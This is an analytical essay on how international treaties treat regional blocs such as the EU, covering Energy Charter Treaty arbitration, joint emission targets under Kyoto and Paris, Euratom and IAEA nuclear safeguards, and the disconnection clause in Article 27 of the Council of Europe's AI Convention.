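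A party that leaves the treaty must still protect existing investments for another 20 years under Article 47(3), as IISD's *United We Leave or Divided We Stay?* explains. The treaty's wording would therefore allow the Danish fund with the solar park to bring a new claim against Spain in the 2040s.

The remaining option was an agreement among the members. The EU and 26 member states signed a declaration in June 2024 and a formal treaty to the same effect on 18 February 2026. The treaty's text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025). The signatories agree that Article 26 "cannot and never could" serve as a basis for arbitration between them, and that the 20-year protection does not extend to such arbitration. They promise to notify tribunals hearing such cases of the agreement. The agreement does not affect awards that governments have already paid voluntarily.

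The signatories wrote "never could" because agreeing that Article 26 would no longer apply would have conceded that it once did, and that the existing awards rested on valid consent. They therefore presented the agreement as an interpretation. The Commission relies on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, under which interpreters must take account of a later agreement "between the parties" about what a treaty means. But the ECT had 53 parties, and at most 27 of them have signed this agreement. The agreement's preamble cites international case law that the right to interpret an agreement authoritatively belongs to the parties, which most naturally means all of them. The EU again answers that Article 26 applies between pairs of parties, so each pair can interpret it for itself.

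A tribunal that saw the agreement as a change to the treaty would have to apply Article 41 of the Vienna Convention. The agreement seems to have been drafted with that article in mind, since it records that the signatories informed the other parties and that non-signatories keep all their rights. Article 16 of the ECT is still an obstacle, because it protects whatever is more favourable to the investor. When the Commission argued in Vattenfall that EU law had modified the ECT, the tribunal thought that Article 16 prohibited such a modification.

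The agreement also has gaps. Hungary did not sign. The Council of the EU's *Draft Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) records that opposition to the plan from one unnamed delegation kept Euratom out, because its participation required unanimity. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), the agreement took effect between Germany and Sweden on 25 June 2026, and France and Bulgaria had joined them by September. It then applied to only 6 of the 325 pairs among the 26 members that signed. Spain, which has the most to gain, had not yet ratified.

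### Would a clause have helped?

A disconnection clause in the 1994 text could have prevented most of the litigation between EU investors and EU governments, but the usual wording might not have been enough. The Warsaw formula of 2005 covers members "in their mutual relations" where an EU rule governs the particular subject. A lawyer for the Danish fund would argue that a company's claim against a government is not a relation between two member states, and that EU law had no rule on investor arbitration. On the second point, the lawyer could cite the Vattenfall tribunal, which held that Articles 267 and 344 TFEU did not concern the same subject as the ECT's provisions on disputes. The formula's proviso on object and purpose would also help the fund, because that tribunal thought closing arbitration to EU investors would work against the treaty's aim of promoting investment.

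The modernised treaty avoids these arguments because its clause deals with investor arbitration by name. Even a clause as clear as that would have covered only some of the claims:

| Case | Where the investor was based | Effect of a clause naming Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall v Germany | Sweden | No arbitration, if the clause covered states that joined the EU after 1994 |
| Electrabel v Hungary | Belgium | No arbitration, if the clause covered states that joined the EU after 1994 |
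| RREEF v Spain | Luxembourg and Jersey | The Luxembourg company is excluded; the Jersey company could still try |
| Eurus v Spain | Japan | None |

In September 2026, a federal judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million on an arbitration award won by Eurus, a Toyota group company based in Tokyo (Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*). Japan is a party to the ECT but not an EU member, so a disconnection clause could not have affected the claim. If the treaty had contained one, some European investors would probably have invested through a company in Switzerland or another non-EU country to keep the right to arbitrate.

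A disconnection clause would not have erased the debts behind the other awards either. Under such a clause, the Danish fund would have had to sue in the Spanish courts, which could have asked the Court of Justice about EU law and might have ruled either way on the subsidies. The fund would also have known, before it built anything, that it could sue only there.

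## Ozone and climate treaties: blocs that meet a joint target

The Danish fund could not have known from the Energy Charter Treaty which rules EU governments would later apply to one another. The ozone and climate treaties avoid that problem by requiring a bloc that wants its own arrangement to file the terms with the treaty's secretariat. The members may then pool their obligations and divide the work unequally, as long as they meet their combined target, which is known as joint fulfilment. The treaty's rules still apply among the members, and only the amount each must do changes.

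### Montreal: one total for the bloc

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its joint fulfilment provision is slightly older than the disconnection clause in the 1988 tax convention. Article 2(8), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Montreal Protocol*, lets members of a regional economic integration organisation "jointly fulfil their obligations" on consumption if their combined consumption stays within their combined limits. They must send the secretariat the terms of their agreement before the date of the reduction it covers. The agreement takes effect only if the organisation and all its members are parties to the protocol.

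Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Because trade between Community members was largely free, national import and export figures would have been hard to trust. This is probably why the Community wanted a single total.

The protocol takes its definition of such an organisation from its parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (a different treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). In the text published by the Czech Ministry of the Environment (2025), the organisation must have "competence in respect of matters governed by this Convention". Two arbitral tribunals read a disconnection clause into similar words in the Energy Charter Treaty. The ozone negotiators wrote a separate paragraph to alter the members' obligations, so they evidently did not think that a definition could do so.

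Suppose three members of a bloc each consumed 100 tonnes of a chemical in the base year, and the protocol requires every party to halve its consumption. Each may consume 50 tonnes on its own, or the three may share a joint limit of 150 tonnes. They choose the joint limit and agree to split it into 80, 50 and 20. The third state then consumes 30 tonnes instead of 20, which takes the total to 160.

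Article 2(8) does not specify who is responsible for the excess. If each state is held to its own limit, the first is 30 tonnes over despite keeping to the agreement, and the third is 20 tonnes under despite breaking the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol closed this gap ten years later.

### Kyoto: Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limits the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries (Centre for International Law, *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997). Its first limits covered 2008 to 2012.

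Under Article 4(1), industrial countries that agree to act jointly count as having met their commitments if their combined emissions do not exceed their combined limits. Any group of them may do this, whether or not they belong to a bloc. Their agreement must state each participant's emission level.

Paragraph 2 requires them to notify the secretariat of the terms on the day they deposit their ratifications, and the secretariat must inform the other countries. The Community and its 15 members gave notice on 31 May 2002, and UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002) reproduces what they sent, so anyone could look up a member's share. Paragraph 3 keeps the agreement in operation for the whole commitment period, so the participants cannot drop it if their emissions are too high.

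Under paragraph 4, a change in a bloc's membership after the protocol's adoption does not affect existing commitments and counts only for commitments adopted later. This mattered because 13 countries joined the EU between 2004 and 2013. Emissions in most of them had collapsed in the 1990s, when their heavy industry closed, and were far below their Kyoto limits. If the EU could have added these countries to its joint total, their surplus would have covered excess emissions in the west. Instead, 11 of them kept their own targets, and Cyprus and Malta had none.

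Western governments could still acquire the eastern surplus despite the freeze, because the protocol also let countries trade emission units. But the freeze meant that they had to buy the units, and that the transfer appeared in both countries' registries.

The rule also applies when a state leaves. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, during the second commitment period (2013 to 2020), but remained part of the joint commitment. According to EU Monitor's *Report on the additional period for fulfilling commitments under the Kyoto Protocol* (2023), the participants could emit 37.6 billion tonnes between them and had to account for 33.7 billion. They included Iceland, which a disconnection clause for EU members would not have covered.

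Paragraphs 5 and 6 set out what happens if the group misses its total. Each participant is responsible for its own level in the agreement. If the group is a bloc that is itself a party, each member is responsible for its notified level "individually, and together with" the organisation. Each country is therefore held to its notified share, not to the limit that the protocol would otherwise have set for it.

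### Dividing an 8% cut

The protocol gave the Community and each of its 15 members the same target, an 8% cut from the base year, which was 1990 for most gases. The ministers had agreed in June 1998 how to divide the cut among the members. The European Commission's *Kyoto Protocol* explains that the national targets reflected each country's relative wealth. The 2002 decision also mentions expected economic growth, the energy mix and the structure of industry.

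A country's five-year limit is its base-year emissions multiplied by its permitted percentage and then by five. For Luxembourg, that is 13.2 million tonnes × 0.72 × 5, or about 47 million tonnes. The table gives some of the shares, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

| Party | Target | Base-year emissions | Change per year | Limit, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
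| Luxembourg | −28% | 13.2 | −3.7 | 47 |
| Germany | −21% | 1,232.4 | −258.8 | 4,868 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | 776.3 | −97.0 | 3,396 |
| France | 0% | 563.9 | 0 | 2,820 |
| Spain | +15% | 289.8 | +43.5 | 1,666 |
| Portugal | +27% | 60.1 | +16.2 | 382 |
| All 15 | −8% | 4,265.5 | −341.2 | 19,621 |

The highest and lowest percentages matter less than they seem to. Luxembourg had the largest percentage cut, but it amounted to only 3.7 million tonnes a year. Germany and the United Kingdom together had to cut 356 million tonnes, more than the reduction required of the whole group, which left room for other states to increase their emissions. The 15 national limits add up to about 19 million tonnes less than the joint limit, so the group would meet its joint target if every state kept to its share.

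### If the total had fallen short

Spain emitted 1,792 million tonnes over the five years, 126 million more than its limit. If each of the other 14 had emitted exactly its limit, the total would have been 19,728 million tonnes, 106 million over the joint target, and the 15 could no longer have relied on Article 4(1).

Spain would then have been responsible, together with the Community, for its excess of 126 million tonnes. Germany, having met its notified level, would not have had to answer for Spain's excess. Portugal would have been judged against its allowed increase of 27% rather than its original target of an 8% cut. Luxembourg would have been in breach if it had cut its emissions by 20%, even though an 8% cut would have been enough had it acted alone. Under the protocol's compliance rules, a party over its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. Spain would have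 had to make up about 164 million tonnes, unless it bought enough units in time.

The Community would also have missed its own 8% target. It seems Germany would not have shared responsibility for Spain's excess emissions, because paragraph 6 makes each state responsible for its own notified level. The preamble to the 2002 decision describes the Community and its members as "jointly responsible" for the 8% target, which could suggest otherwise, but it uses the phrase to explain the members' duty under Community law to help the Community succeed.

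### What happened

Emissions from the 15 states totalled 18,801 million tonnes, 820 million below the joint limit, according to the European Environment Agency's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe* (2014). Emissions averaged 11.8% below the base year. The United Kingdom alone was 414 million tonnes under its limit, more than three times the amount by which Spain exceeded its own. The agency attributed 30% to 50% of the fall in EU emissions to the recession.

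Even so, EU documents differ on whether one state missing its target could have mattered. An early progress report, reproduced on EU Monitor, states that missing a national target has no consequences under the protocol as long as the EU meets the joint one, although EU law still binds each state to its share. The European Environment Agency wrote in 2014 that formal compliance by the 15 still depended on each of them. It was worried about Italy, which was about 18 million tonnes short.

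Article 4(1) supports the progress report, because compliance under it depends only on the total. The agency's concern probably came from the accounting. Each government had to surrender one unit for every tonne its country emitted, and the British government could keep its spare units instead of giving them to Italy. The 15 could therefore emit well below their joint limit and still have too few units to surrender.

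Governments had until 18 November 2015 to match their emissions in Kyoto's first commitment period with units, according to climatechange.ie's *EU meets Kyoto targets under first commitment period*. The European Commission states that the EU and its members met their commitments. Nobody had to use the rules for missed targets, so it is unknown how well they would have worked.

### Paris: shares without a fixed penalty

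Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets, called nationally determined contributions. Article 4(16) lets them act jointly. They must notify the secretariat of the terms of their joint agreement when they submit their contributions, "including the emission level allocated to each Party", and the secretariat passes those terms on. Article 4(17) makes each participant responsible for its allocated level. Article 4(18) adds that if a bloc is itself a party, its members are responsible both individually and together with the bloc.

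Unlike under Kyoto, this responsibility applies even if the group meets its total. But it is weaker, because the agreement does not oblige countries to achieve their targets. They must account for their emissions, report on progress and deal with a compliance committee that cannot punish them. The agreement also has no equivalent of Kyoto's freeze on membership changes.

The EU and its members have a joint target of cutting net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The Council of the European Union's *The update of the nationally determined contribution of the European Union* (2023) lists each state's required cut from 2005 levels in road transport, buildings, farming and other sectors, ranging from 10% for Bulgaria to 50% for Germany and several others. It also lists each state's target for absorbing carbon in forests and soils. It gives only an EU-wide cut of 62% for power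 stations and large factories, which trade emission allowances across the EU.

An outsider therefore cannot work out Germany's total limit for 2030. The omission is defensible because a German power station may buy allowances from a Polish one and no national limit exists. In the second period, the Kyoto participants handled this by giving the EU its own share, 15.8 of the 37.6 billion tonnes, to cover the sectors in the trading system. The 2023 submission comes close to this solution but does not express it as an emission level for the EU.

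The EU's target for 2035 is less definite. The Council of the European Union's *EU submission of an updated Nationally Determined Contribution* (2025), which ministers approved on 5 November 2025, gives an "indicative" cut of between 66.25% and 72.5%. The lower figure is on a straight line from a 55% cut in 2030 to net zero in 2050, and the higher figure is on a straight line from the same starting point to a 90% cut in 2040.

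In the entry for the terms of joint action, the submission confirms that the EU and its members will act together, but it has "[placeholder for post-2030 policy framework]" in place of the national shares. The EU had not yet written the legislation that would divide the work. Until it notifies the shares, no member has a national level for 2035 that Article 4(18) could make it responsible for. Kyoto's rule was better for outsiders because the EU and its members had to submit the shares when they ratified, almost six years before the commitment period began.

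### Compared with a disconnection clause

Under the Warsaw clause, outsiders have to find the relevant EU rules themselves, whereas under Kyoto they had a table with a percentage for each state. The table did not show what Portugal was doing about its power stations, but outsiders could check the result without knowing that.

The EU can change the rules behind a disconnection clause without notice, whereas Kyoto fixed a bloc's joint-target agreement for the commitment period. The Commission recalculated the tonnages in 2010 but left the percentages unchanged. Paris is looser, and the EU raised its national shares for 2030 in 2023, after the period had started. But it notified the new figures, so the other parties could see both the old and new shares.

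If Germany breaks an EU rule that it applies to France under a disconnection clause, the matter normally stays inside the EU. By contrast, Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol would have let Norway hold both Spain and the Community responsible for Spain's own emissions target, but only if the bloc had missed its joint target.

### Why it works for tonnes

Joint fulfilment needs a common unit. The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol converts six gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. Joint fulfilment also requires that countries outside the bloc not mind where in the bloc emissions are cut. Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Luxembourg warms Norway as much as a tonne emitted in Portugal. Joint fulfilment would work badly for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain downwind, because Norway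 would want the cut in Britain and would get little from one in Greece.

Most standards of conduct fail both tests. If the convention requires a risk assessment before a developer in Munich releases an AI system, two assessments in Lyon do not make up for the missing one. They do not protect the person whom the system injures in Munich, and it makes no sense to add up assessments across countries. Likewise, if the police fail to protect a trafficking victim, protecting more victims elsewhere does not make up for it. An AI treaty could use joint fulfilment for a quantity, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, if the other parties did not mind which member of the bloc had the data centres.

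A duty to notify does not require numerical targets. A treaty on conduct could require a bloc to file the rules its members apply among themselves, and hold the bloc to those rules until it filed a new version. Norway could then find the 30-day rule in the hypothetical convention on AI accidents as easily as Portugal's 27%.

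## Nuclear safeguards: regional inspectors checked by the international agency

Norway could use published emissions figures to check whether the EU had met its joint Kyoto target, but checking that no plutonium has gone missing from a plant in Germany requires someone to go in and measure it. These checks on nuclear material are called safeguards. In the 1970s, both Euratom, whose inspectors worked for the states' own bloc, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a global body founded in 1957, claimed the right to carry them out in Western Europe.

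### Euratom's head start

Euratom began work in 1958 with unusually strong powers (Ozga, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, 2001). Its inspectors dealt directly with plant operators, and it formally owned its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium. It could punish violations by withdrawing material or taking over a plant, and disputes went to the Court of Justice. The IAEA did not yet have a safeguards system.

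The United States wanted to sell reactors and fuel to Euratom's six members. US policy required outside control over nuclear exports, but in 1958 the government agreed to let Euratom do the inspecting. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to President Eisenhower and predicted that other regions would demand their own equivalents, such as a "Latinatom". The American governor on the agency's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Washington gave priority to tying a peaceful Germany into Western Europe. American negotiators also believed that Euratom would break off the talks rather than admit American or IAEA inspectors.

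The Soviet Union therefore could not see into the nuclear industry of West Germany, the country it distrusted most, and for several years it sided with the opponents of IAEA safeguards. Even the United States, a close ally, struggled to check Euratom's work. Their written agreement provided for visits to show that the system was effective, but Euratom withheld its inspection reports and would not let the Americans compare its records with the material in the plants. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not evaluate Euratom's safeguards, so other outsiders had little chance of doing so.

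### What each side got in 1973

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, and lets them conclude this agreement "either individually or together with other States". The treaty gives regional inspectors no role. Five of Euratom's six members (Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had no nuclear weapons, and they refused to ratify until they knew what the agreement would require.

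Their governments apparently told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the treaty's safeguards while the IAEA made "spot checks" on Euratom. The IAEA could not accept this because the treaty had given it that job. But if it insisted on inspecting as though Euratom did not exist, West Germany might stay out of the treaty.

The two sides signed a compromise in Brussels on 5 April 1973, joined by Denmark and Ireland, which had just entered the Community. Article 3 of *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (IAEA, 1973) requires Euratom to apply its own safeguards and cooperate with the IAEA. The IAEA must verify the "findings" of Euratom's system, including through "independent measurements and observations".

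Because the IAEA verifies Euratom's "findings", its inspectors can measure nuclear material themselves. Suppose a German plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, so its books should show 105 kg. The operator takes stock and finds 104.6 kg, leaving 0.4 kg unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error. Euratom collects these figures, keeps the central accounts and reports changes to the IAEA every month. If the IAEA could check only that Euratom had an accounting system, it would have to take the 104.6 kg on trust.

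| Matter | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports and keeps central accounts | Receives Euratom's reports and examines plant records |
| Routine inspections | Does most of the inspecting | Makes its own measurements at agreed points, with some unannounced visits |
| Inadequate information | Must consult at once; its agreement is needed for access to extra places | May make special inspections |
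| Unresolved doubt | May give the IAEA's board reassurance | The board may demand urgent action, or find that it cannot verify the material |

The bottom row shows the IAEA's real protection. Euratom can object to individual inspectors and take many disputes to arbitration, but it cannot arbitrate a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted. The board can report such a finding to the United Nations Security Council. Euratom can therefore delay the IAEA, but it cannot force the agency to confirm that the bloc has diverted nothing.

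One provision resembles a disconnection clause. The IAEA may inspect material before it leaves the states covered by the agreement or when it arrives from outside, "except for transfers within the Community". The agreement defines the Community to include all the territory under the Euratom Treaty, so the exception seems to cover shipments from Germany to France, which had nuclear weapons and was not a party to the agreement. Such shipments avoid inspection at the border, but the IAEA can still measure the material in the German plant, and Euratom must notify the agency of large shipments that leave the covered states.

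When a state without nuclear weapons joins Euratom, it moves to the joint agreement and the IAEA suspends any earlier safeguards agreement with it. This happens only after Euratom has confirmed that it is ready to apply its safeguards there.

### Less inspection in return for good inspection

The agreement limits the IAEA's routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. If E is 400, the maximum is 30 × 20 = 600 person-days. The maximum for such plants is never below 450 person-days, while a reactor's is 50.

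The IAEA normally inspects less than the maximum allowed. How much it inspects depends partly on whether Euratom's safeguards are independent of plant operators, whether Euratom reports promptly and whether its reports match the IAEA's own results. The two organisations then agree on an estimate of the IAEA's inspection effort for each plant. This estimate limits the IAEA only while Euratom keeps up its reports and its own inspections. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has not done so, a joint liaison committee must meet as soon as possible and may propose a new estimate.

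A protocol to the agreement was meant to prevent duplication. The two bodies were to inspect at the same time, and IAEA inspectors were to watch Euratom's inspectors wherever that was enough. IAEA inspectors could do more if it was essential, urgent and unforeseeable, or if the detailed arrangements provided for it. Inspectors from both bodies later worked in joint teams at some plants.

The agreement took a long time to put into practice. The five original states ratified the NPT in May 1975, the safeguards agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, and the parties settled the last arrangements for important plants only in March 1979. They still disagreed about who was in charge, and Howlett (1990) wrote in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice* that the relationship had centred on which organisation should have primary responsibility in Western Europe.

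Having the IAEA check Euratom's inspectors was also wasteful. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom states, and Euratom probably took at least as many. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, thought that about half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, Euratom's commissioner, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced the old arrangements with the principle of "one job, one person", supported by quality checks. The two bodies agreed to share laboratories, use the same equipment and replace inspectors with instruments where possible. Blix told the IAEA's board in June that member states would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA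 still had to have enough information to reach its own conclusions.

The IAEA's inspection effort fell sharply:

| Place | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First plant making fuel with plutonium | about 650 | 330, while not fully operating |
| Second plant making fuel with plutonium | about 410 | 290 in 1993 |
| All the Euratom states covered | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

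The total number of inspection person-days fell by 60%, partly because two large facilities closed. Thorstensen and Chitumbo both worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, so this was the agency's assessment of its own reform. Person-days also measure inspection effort, not the chance of catching a diversion. Still, the savings allowed the IAEA to move staff to places such as the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

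The IAEA is least independent of Euratom at ordinary reactors. Under the partnership, a single inspector from either organisation could make an interim visit, and Euratom could install and remove the sealed surveillance units. To check Euratom's equipment and data, the IAEA relied on tamper-indicating devices and reviewed the recordings with Euratom in Luxembourg, often without sending its own inspector to the reactor. This risk is probably acceptable where fuel comes in large, countable assemblies, but the arrangement would be a poor model for a plant that processes plutonium as powder.

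The IAEA later reduced inspections again in EU states with significant nuclear activities, but only after it was confident that a state's nuclear activities were purely peaceful. It therefore relied on its own judgment of each state as well as on trust in Euratom.

### The charge of self-inspection

Cole and the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members were inspecting themselves, while Japan objected that Europeans were getting a privilege that others lacked.

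Euratom's defenders could answer the first complaint that it was independent of any one government and had stronger legal powers than the IAEA. But France had already shown that a powerful member could resist its inspectors. The Euratom Treaty exempts material that is being specially processed for defence. Euratom argued that the exemption began only when the special processing began, whereas France applied it to the whole chain of production for weapons. In 1961 France opposed inspection of its Marcoule plutonium plant and its Pierrelatte enrichment site, and Ozga judges that France succeeded in undermining Euratom's oversight. This is a good reason not to rely on a bloc's inspectors alone, though it does not show that Euratom would have ignored a theft from a civil plant in Belgium.

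The IAEA's right to take its own measurements was the better answer. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on that right in 1970–71, when an IAEA committee drew up the model for all NPT safeguards agreements. Japan wanted the agency to verify only that a state was carrying out its own controls. Japan and the Euratom states eventually accepted independent measurements.

Japan's complaint about privilege led to a similar agreement, which entered into force in December 1977. To benefit from the coordination protocol, Japan had to build a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The favourable terms depended on the quality of the inspectorate, and a single state could qualify. The IAEA's negotiators said the special arrangements for Europe and Japan rested only on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer, a former IAEA official, calls this "a convenient fiction"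 and says the real purpose was to get Germany and Japan to ratify the NPT. He is probably right about the motive, but the technical conditions did affect how much inspecting the IAEA did.

In 1967 the European Community's members without nuclear weapons also complained of unequal treatment. They and Japan opposed a treaty that imposed safeguards only on states like themselves. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America* traces the 1977 agreement under which the IAEA applies safeguards in the United States to that dispute.

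The principle behind the 1973 compromise is that outsiders accept a bloc's enforcement of a treaty among its members if an independent body can check the results. None of the disconnection clauses examined earlier creates such a check. Under the Warsaw clause, Norway has a right to full application, but the clause provides no inspectors to check whether a German authority is applying the rules. Nuclear safeguards also have the advantage that the Euratom states and everyone else are trying to detect the same thing, the diversion of material to weapons. If Euratom had used a laxer standard, accurate IAEA inspections would have shown only that its members met that standard.

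### Argentina and Brazil

The Latin American inspectorate that Cole had feared was set up in 1991, but with an outside check. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, had stayed out of the NPT and until the late 1980s claimed the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. In November 1990 they announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material and started inspecting each other, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they renounced all nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system.

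Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement on 13 December 1991, and it took effect on 4 March 1994. Article 2 of the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) closely follows the Euratom formula. ABACC applies its safeguards, and the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings with independent measurements and takes account of how effective the regional system is.

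Euratom's members had to accept IAEA safeguards because they were joining the NPT, whereas Argentina and Brazil asked for them voluntarily. The 1991 agreement lets the IAEA examine especially sensitive plant designs on the premises of either country or ABACC, so the documents never have to leave. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA examines such designs on Euratom's premises.

ABACC also differs in kind from Euratom. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, attributes Euratom's extraordinary legal powers to the supranational character of European integration. ABACC has only two members. Their old rivalry gives each a reason to watch the other closely, but if they agreed to overlook each other's breaches, there would be no third member to object. The IAEA's check therefore matters even more for ABACC than for Euratom.

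In June 1995 the IAEA's board authorised its staff to confirm by letter that the four-party agreement met the requirements of the NPT and of the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, according to *INFCIRC/435/Mod.3*. Argentina joined the NPT that year and Brazil in 1998, and both kept ABACC. The IAEA was thus willing to accept a regional system built outside the NPT once it could verify the results itself.

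Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine is a harder case. The NPT bans nuclear weapons but allows nuclear propulsion, and the 1973 agreement lets a European state take material out of safeguards for that use under an arrangement with the IAEA. The details of how the IAEA would apply safeguards to the Brazilian submarine's fuel were still unclear in 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Euratom had a similar problem at Marcoule, where its inspectors could not check nuclear material that a member state was using for military purposes.

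## Article 27 of the Council of Europe's AI Convention

Article 27 of the AI Convention combines a savings clause for every party with a disconnection clause for the EU, under which EU members follow EU rules among themselves. Under the nuclear agreements, outsiders can rely on the IAEA to check what a regional inspectorate reports, but the AI Convention has no equivalent body.

### What the article provides

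Under paragraph 1, parties that "have already concluded an agreement or treaty" on the convention's subject, or have otherwise established relations on it, may keep using that arrangement as long as this is "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the convention. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) gives international trade agreements as an example.

Suppose Britain and Japan have an older trade agreement that forbids either government from demanding a company's source code, and a British regulator suspects a Japanese recruitment system of bias against women. Article 26 of the AI Convention requires Britain to give its oversight bodies the powers they need. If the regulator can find the bias by testing the system with sample applications, Britain can respect both treaties. If only the source code would reveal it, the ban works against the convention's purpose of keeping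 AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Britain probably could not rely on Article 27(1) to apply the ban.

The word "already" makes this clause narrower than Article 39(2) of the Budapest Convention, which also covers later agreements. If Britain and Japan made a new agreement in 2030, the general law of treaties would apply. The later treaty would normally prevail between them, but only within the limits of Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which include notifying the other parties of the change.

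Paragraph 2 sets no such time limit for EU members, which "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters within the convention's scope. A regulation that the EU adopts in 2030 will count as much as the AI Act of 2024. The explanatory report justifies this by citing the EU's increased integration, particularly in regulating AI.

Both conditions on the EU clause come from the Warsaw formula of 2005. EU members must not prejudice the convention's object and purpose, and the convention still applies in full to their relations with other parties. But Article 27 sets a looser test for when EU rules apply instead of the convention. The Warsaw formula requires an EU rule that governs the particular subject and applies to the specific case, whereas Article 27 refers to EU rules "governing the matters within the scope of this Convention".

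The difference could matter where EU law has a gap. Article 19, for example, requires parties to seek public discussion of important questions about AI. If EU law had no rule on this, the convention would clearly apply between two EU members under the Warsaw wording. It would probably apply under Article 27 too, because no EU rule would govern the matter. But the EU could argue that its legislation governs AI as a whole and that it deliberately left out such a rule.

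The explanatory report says paragraph 2 "permits" members to apply EU law, while the treaty uses "shall". The treaty's wording prevails because, as the report's introduction states, the report is not an authoritative interpretation. According to the report, the drafters meant EU law to include court decisions, as in the cybercrime protocol, and the principles of the EU legal order. One of these principles is mutual trust, which the Court of Justice defended in its opinion on the European Convention on Human Rights. If EU law obliged a French authority to accept a German check on an AI system without repeating it, the authority could also cite Article 27.

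The last sentence of paragraph 2 is new. The television, tax and Warsaw clauses covered only members, but this sentence extends the same treatment to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". According to the explanatory report, it concerns countries that participate in the EU's internal market or are subject to "internal market treatment". These include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. They may also include a neighbour such as Ukraine in any sector where it trades on internal-market terms in return for following EU rules.

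In the imaginary 2030 convention, the clause covered only EU members, so Germany and Norway had to use a 10-day deadline even if both preferred the EU's 30 days. The new sentence seems to remove that problem.

### From the mandate to the final text

The negotiations began with a "zero draft" of 30 June 2022, in which the Council of Europe (2022) repeated the Warsaw formula almost word for word, including its reference to the defunct European Community. The savings clause covered future agreements as well as existing ones.

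On 18 August the Commission proposed instructions for its part in the talks. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) calls for "a disconnection clause that allows" members to keep applying EU law among themselves, and for the EU's right to become a party. The adopted clause uses "shall". In 2019 the Commission had asked for "shall" in the cybercrime protocol and got "may". The Commission evidently did not think the verb mattered much, since its memorandum, reproduced on EU Monitor, described the zero draft's clause as "a possibility" for members although that clause used "shall".

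Governments accepted the request for a disconnection clause but disagreed about their own role. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) contains two versions of the mandate, which the Czech presidency offered them in October 2022. Both left the wording on disconnection unchanged. Option A expressly allowed that part of the subject might fall within the member states' own powers, and it reserved national security to them. Option B was meant to keep national security out of the convention because the planned AI Act was to exclude it too.

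The final mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), kept Option A's reference to divided powers. It authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters of exclusive EU competence and let governments decide later whether to sign the convention themselves.

The clause then changed considerably. Negotiators use square brackets for text they have not agreed.

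| Text | Savings clause for all parties | Conditions on the EU clause | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 and 6 January 2023 | Existing and future agreements, with a proviso | Object and purpose; full application with others | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, if both sides agree |
| 7 July 2023 | None | None | The same, but with an exemption for the EU and its members, all in brackets |
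| 18 December 2023 | Existing agreements, no proviso, in brackets | None; the EU clause is in brackets too | Any peaceful means, with the exemption, all in brackets |
| 15 March 2024 | Existing agreements, with a proviso | Object and purpose; full application with others | Any peaceful means, including the Conference of the Parties; no exemption |

The revised draft that the Council of Europe (2023) issued in January kept the 2022 wording. By July, only one sentence remained, under which EU members would apply EU rules among themselves. This version favored the EU more than any other, and it no longer included a savings clause for other countries.

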